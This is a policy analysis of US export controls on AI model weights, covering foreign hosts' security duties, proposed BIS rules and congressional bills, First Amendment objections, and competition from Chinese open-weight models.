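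The Malaysian case has changed the most. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice about export filing codes, describes an "intensive application process" for national status under the 2025 rule, with a review by several agencies. Even an operator that passed could not have hosted the weights at its own site. Now the developer can send the weights to Johor without a license, even if the operator has never had a security review.

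If the operator needed new chips, BIS could make security a condition of the license, but the operator may not need any. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so an eight-chip server has about 2.3 terabytes, more than enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A server that reached Malaysia before November 19, 2026 would normally have come without a license that BIS enforced, and so without conditions. The operator could run the model on it with no security obligations except those in the contract and Malaysian law.

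The 2025 rule would have required the same protection for weights in Norway as in the Emirates, even though BIS placed Norway among its closest partners. BIS now has no license through which to require it. Since 2025, Norway's Electronic Communications Act has required data center operators to register with the authorities and keep their services adequately secure, but it sets no special standard for AI models. The developer still has its duty under Article 55 even though Norway is outside the EU, because it sells the model in the EU.

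## Proposals for a new control on model weights and the legal objections

The US government could again require foreign hosts to secure model weights, through either BIS or Congress. BIS could return closed weights to its control list under a narrower control, or write a security standard into its chip licenses. Congress could pass a law requiring developers to get approval for advanced models. None of the bills before Congress in early December 2026 appears to set rules for how foreign data centers protect the weights of American models, so the designs below combine published proposals with parts of the 2025 rule.

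### Before and after publication

All of these designs depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, there are several points at which BIS can identify a company, require a license from it and punish it for a violation. The developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train the model, and it then holds the finished weights on servers that it owns or rents. It may give its foreign engineers access to the weights or send copies to hosts abroad.

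Once a model's weights are published, people who have never dealt with the developer can pass copies to one another. If BIS ordered an American developer to withdraw a model a week after posting it, users in Shanghai would keep their copies and could remove the safeguards. Chip controls would still limit how many people those users could serve with a large model, but would do little about smaller models. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these run on a personal device.

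### A narrower entry on the control list

BIS could create a new list entry without waiting for Congress. As under ECCN 4E091, a developer would need authorization to send a closed model's weights abroad, and a host would need it to pass them to another company. The American Action Forum, a think tank, suggests using well-defined criteria to restrict access to core models but not to low-risk commercial applications. A bank in Mumbai could then use an American chatbot freely, but a company that wanted the underlying model's weights would be subject to the control.

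BIS could also drop the country ranking that caused diplomatic trouble in 2025. It could waive the license requirement for any host outside Macau and Country Group D:5 that met a standard based on the old paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. An Indian-owned data center would then qualify on the same terms as an American one. The host would have to cap outgoing data, keep logs and vet its staff, and the developer would have to obtain an outside assessor's report before sending the weights. BIS would enforce these duties with the usual EAR penalties.

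The hard part of a new control is deciding which models to cover. Training operations are easy to count, but a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be more capable than other models trained with the same number of operations. BIS could use the results of government tests instead, but a developer would not know whether it needed a license until the testers had finished.

The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 may have contained something similar. Supporters of a new entry can ask for one now, while BIS is taking comments on the November rule.

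### A security standard in chip licenses

BIS could instead publish a minimum security standard and attach it to every license for advanced chips. A host that accepted the chips would have to protect any closed weights it loaded onto them. BIS would enforce the standard like any other license condition. Its published terms for chip sales to China are a precedent.

The drawback is that many likely hosts, such as a Norwegian company or an American one in Malaysia, need no license. BIS could cover some of them by attaching the standard to its exemptions as well. For example, it could require the monthly reports on chips for American companies in Malaysia to come with an assessor's statement about the host's security. That would still leave out Norway and any servers that reached Malaysia before the November rule.

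### A licensing statute

Congress could place the duty on the developer, wherever it stores the model. The closest current proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and that independent organizations would help evaluate it. The requirement would apply when a model is released, not when it is exported.

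Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, and mention no security duty for foreign hosts in any of them. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention one either.

A new control on model weights would not be hard to add. Congress could let a developer store closed weights only at sites that meet a federal standard, and require it to report a theft within days even if nobody had been hurt. Commerce would enforce the law against the developer, which has offices and money in the United States, and the developer would require its hosts by contract to meet the same duties. The rule would then apply equally in Norway, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The main drawback is delay, because Congress would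 have to pass a bill and the president would have to sign it. Even then, the rule might not take effect quickly. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI draft, for example, would not start for 18 months.

### Bills on chips and model theft

Several other bills deal with exports or theft more directly.

| Bill and House sponsor | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, Rep. Mike Lawler | Let BIS require licenses for foreign persons' remote use of controlled items | Passed the House in January 2026 |
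| AI OVERWATCH Act, Rep. Brian Mast | Require licenses for advanced chips going to countries of concern and let Congress block sales | House committee approved it on January 21, 2026; Senate version sent to committee on April 30 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, Rep. Bill Huizenga | Have the government identify foreign entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions | House committee approved an amended version on April 22, 2026 |

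The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip sales to adversaries much like arms sales. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists the Senate version as bipartisan.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Mast proposed in June, would add the same license requirement to the Export Control Reform Act. It defines an allied country as any country in the EAR's Country Group A on January 1, 2026. The UAE was still in Group D:4 on that date, so it would not count as an ally even though BIS has since moved it to Group A.

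The model theft bill comes closest to addressing the security of weights. The official text from the U.S. Congress lists model weights among the things that others might acquire without permission, but the bill mainly targets copying a model by asking it questions and using its answers. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that do this and to consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist. These penalties would apply to the thief, so a Malaysian data center that protected weights poorly would have no new duty. A Senate bill with the same stated purpose went to the Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252* (2026).

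Another House bill aims to make exporting American AI systems easier. Open States' *HR 6996* (2026) records no step after its referral to committee in January. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Published information

The first legal difficulty is that the EAR do not apply to most "published" technology and software. Information is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer could therefore escape a control on closed weights by publishing them, which would also end its hosts' duties.

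BIS exempted open-weight models from the 2025 rule's control on model weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption could push countries in the rule's middle group toward open-source AI as an "escape hatch" from American controls.

A company that sells access to a closed model has little reason to use this exclusion, because it would be giving its product away. The exclusion is therefore a weak objection to a security rule for hosts, but it becomes a serious one if the government also wants to control open-weight models.

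Even then, the government could reasonably answer that BIS wrote the exclusion into its own regulations and has narrowed it before. BIS provided in 2020 that certain files for 3D-printing guns remain under the EAR even after someone posts them online. It could make a similar exception for the most capable models, so that a developer would need a license before first uploading the weights. That would not recover copies already in circulation, and it would raise the most serious form of the free speech problem.

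The administration has shown little interest in a new control on model weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against blanket controls and in favor of judging models one at a time.

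### The limits of the 2018 Act

Cremean (2026) treats the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as central to the effort to balance innovation, technological advantage and security. But the Act covers exports and gives the government no general power to decide which products an American company may release at home. In a May 2026 Lawfare interview, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing regime in practice anyway, through a series of separate steps.

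This limit matters much more for a MONITOR-style approval than for a rule on foreign hosts, because copying weights to a server in Frankfurt is clearly an export, while it is less certain that remote use is one. An essay in Just Security argues that rules written for single transfers between known parties are a bad fit for AI systems that answer questions from anonymous users worldwide.

The Act also has a special procedure for "emerging and foundational" technologies, which Commerce cited in its June letter to Anthropic. Before adding a technology to the list, officials must take public comments and consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. In the Act's general statement of policy, Congress added that unilateral controls are usually less effective when foreign suppliers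 widely offer the same item. A company challenging a new listing could cite capable Chinese models on each of these points.

BIS has two good replies. It could use the Act's general power to maintain a control list, which does not depend on the special procedure. It could also argue that foreign suppliers do not offer the same item. A Chinese open-weight model may be a substitute for an older American one, but nobody in China lawfully sells the weights of a more capable closed American model.

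### Are weights speech?

A new law would settle most doubts about BIS's authority, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they speak.

The computer scientist Daniel Bernstein raised this objection to the EAR in the 1990s, when the regulations required him to get a license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion without a firm deadline or court review. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

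Model weights are harder to see as expression, since programmers don't read them to learn each other's ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, therefore treats weights primarily as instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are built from expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". If courts accepted that claim, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

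Other scholars focus on the answers a model gives. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) relies on people's right to receive information and on companies' editorial choices about training data and safeguards. Salib (2024), by contrast, argues that an AI's answers do not communicate its creators' thoughts, just as a child's speech does not express its parents'. He would still apply a milder form of review to laws that burden tools for speaking. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also takes a middle position, accepting that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

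A security rule for hosts could probably survive even if weights are speech. It would govern how a data center stores a secret file without restricting what a developer may say, much as a fire code governs a newspaper's printing plant. Courts usually uphold such a rule if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than it needs to. Preventing a foreign military from stealing a model should qualify. A ban on publishing weights, or a system in which officials decide whether the public may use a model at all, would be much more vulnerable.

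In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that lawmakers need not wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. He considers the answer unclear, but says any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

The Supreme Court set out the classic version of those protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The ruling required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Applying these requirements to model weights would mean published criteria, a short deadline and a prompt hearing at which the government had to justify a refusal. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic included none of these protections.

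BIS could adopt the criteria and the deadline itself. Congress would probably have to provide for court review, because the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. The government would have to show a judge sensitive evidence about what a model can do, and it could no longer block an export by failing to answer. But these protections would give developers much of the predictability that critics of the June letter wanted.

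### Would buyers turn to Chinese models?

The main industry objection is commercial. If the United States alone makes its models harder to obtain, foreign customers can download Chinese ones for nothing. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. American developers also face competition on price and from models that customers can host themselves, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

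The June shutdown is the best example for this argument. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run, regardless of borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Rio must have started work well before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, so its model is evidence that governments want an alternative, but not that the letter prompted them to seek one.

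China can also profit from free models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes Chinese companies giving the weights away and selling the technology around them, and compares this approach to Huawei's in telecommunications. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to abandon controls that fail to achieve their aims.

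A campaign led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association seems to have helped keep open-weight models out of the government's AI risk review, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press.

The argument is strong against sudden shutdowns and national quotas, which leave a willing customer with nothing to buy, but much weaker against a security standard for hosts. A ministry that wants complete control of its own copy will probably choose an open-weight model whatever BIS does. A customer that pays for a closed model wants abilities that free models lack, and a yearly security audit adds little to the cost of a large data center. The audit would matter more to a small local host, which might lose the business to an American cloud company.

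BIS could also use the 2025 rule's rising threshold in a new entry, so that the entry covered only models with no free equivalent.

Controls also have a competitive rationale. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that export controls help preserve America's technological, economic and national security advantages. If the American lead is only a few months, a Chinese developer that stole the weights of the best closed model could erase it in a day. Companies worried about Chinese competition therefore have a reason to want secure hosts.

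Beijing's policy could also change the calculation. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. If it restricted new releases, foreign buyers could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for better ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Those models would give foreign buyers an alternative, and BIS could still require hosts to protect closed weights.
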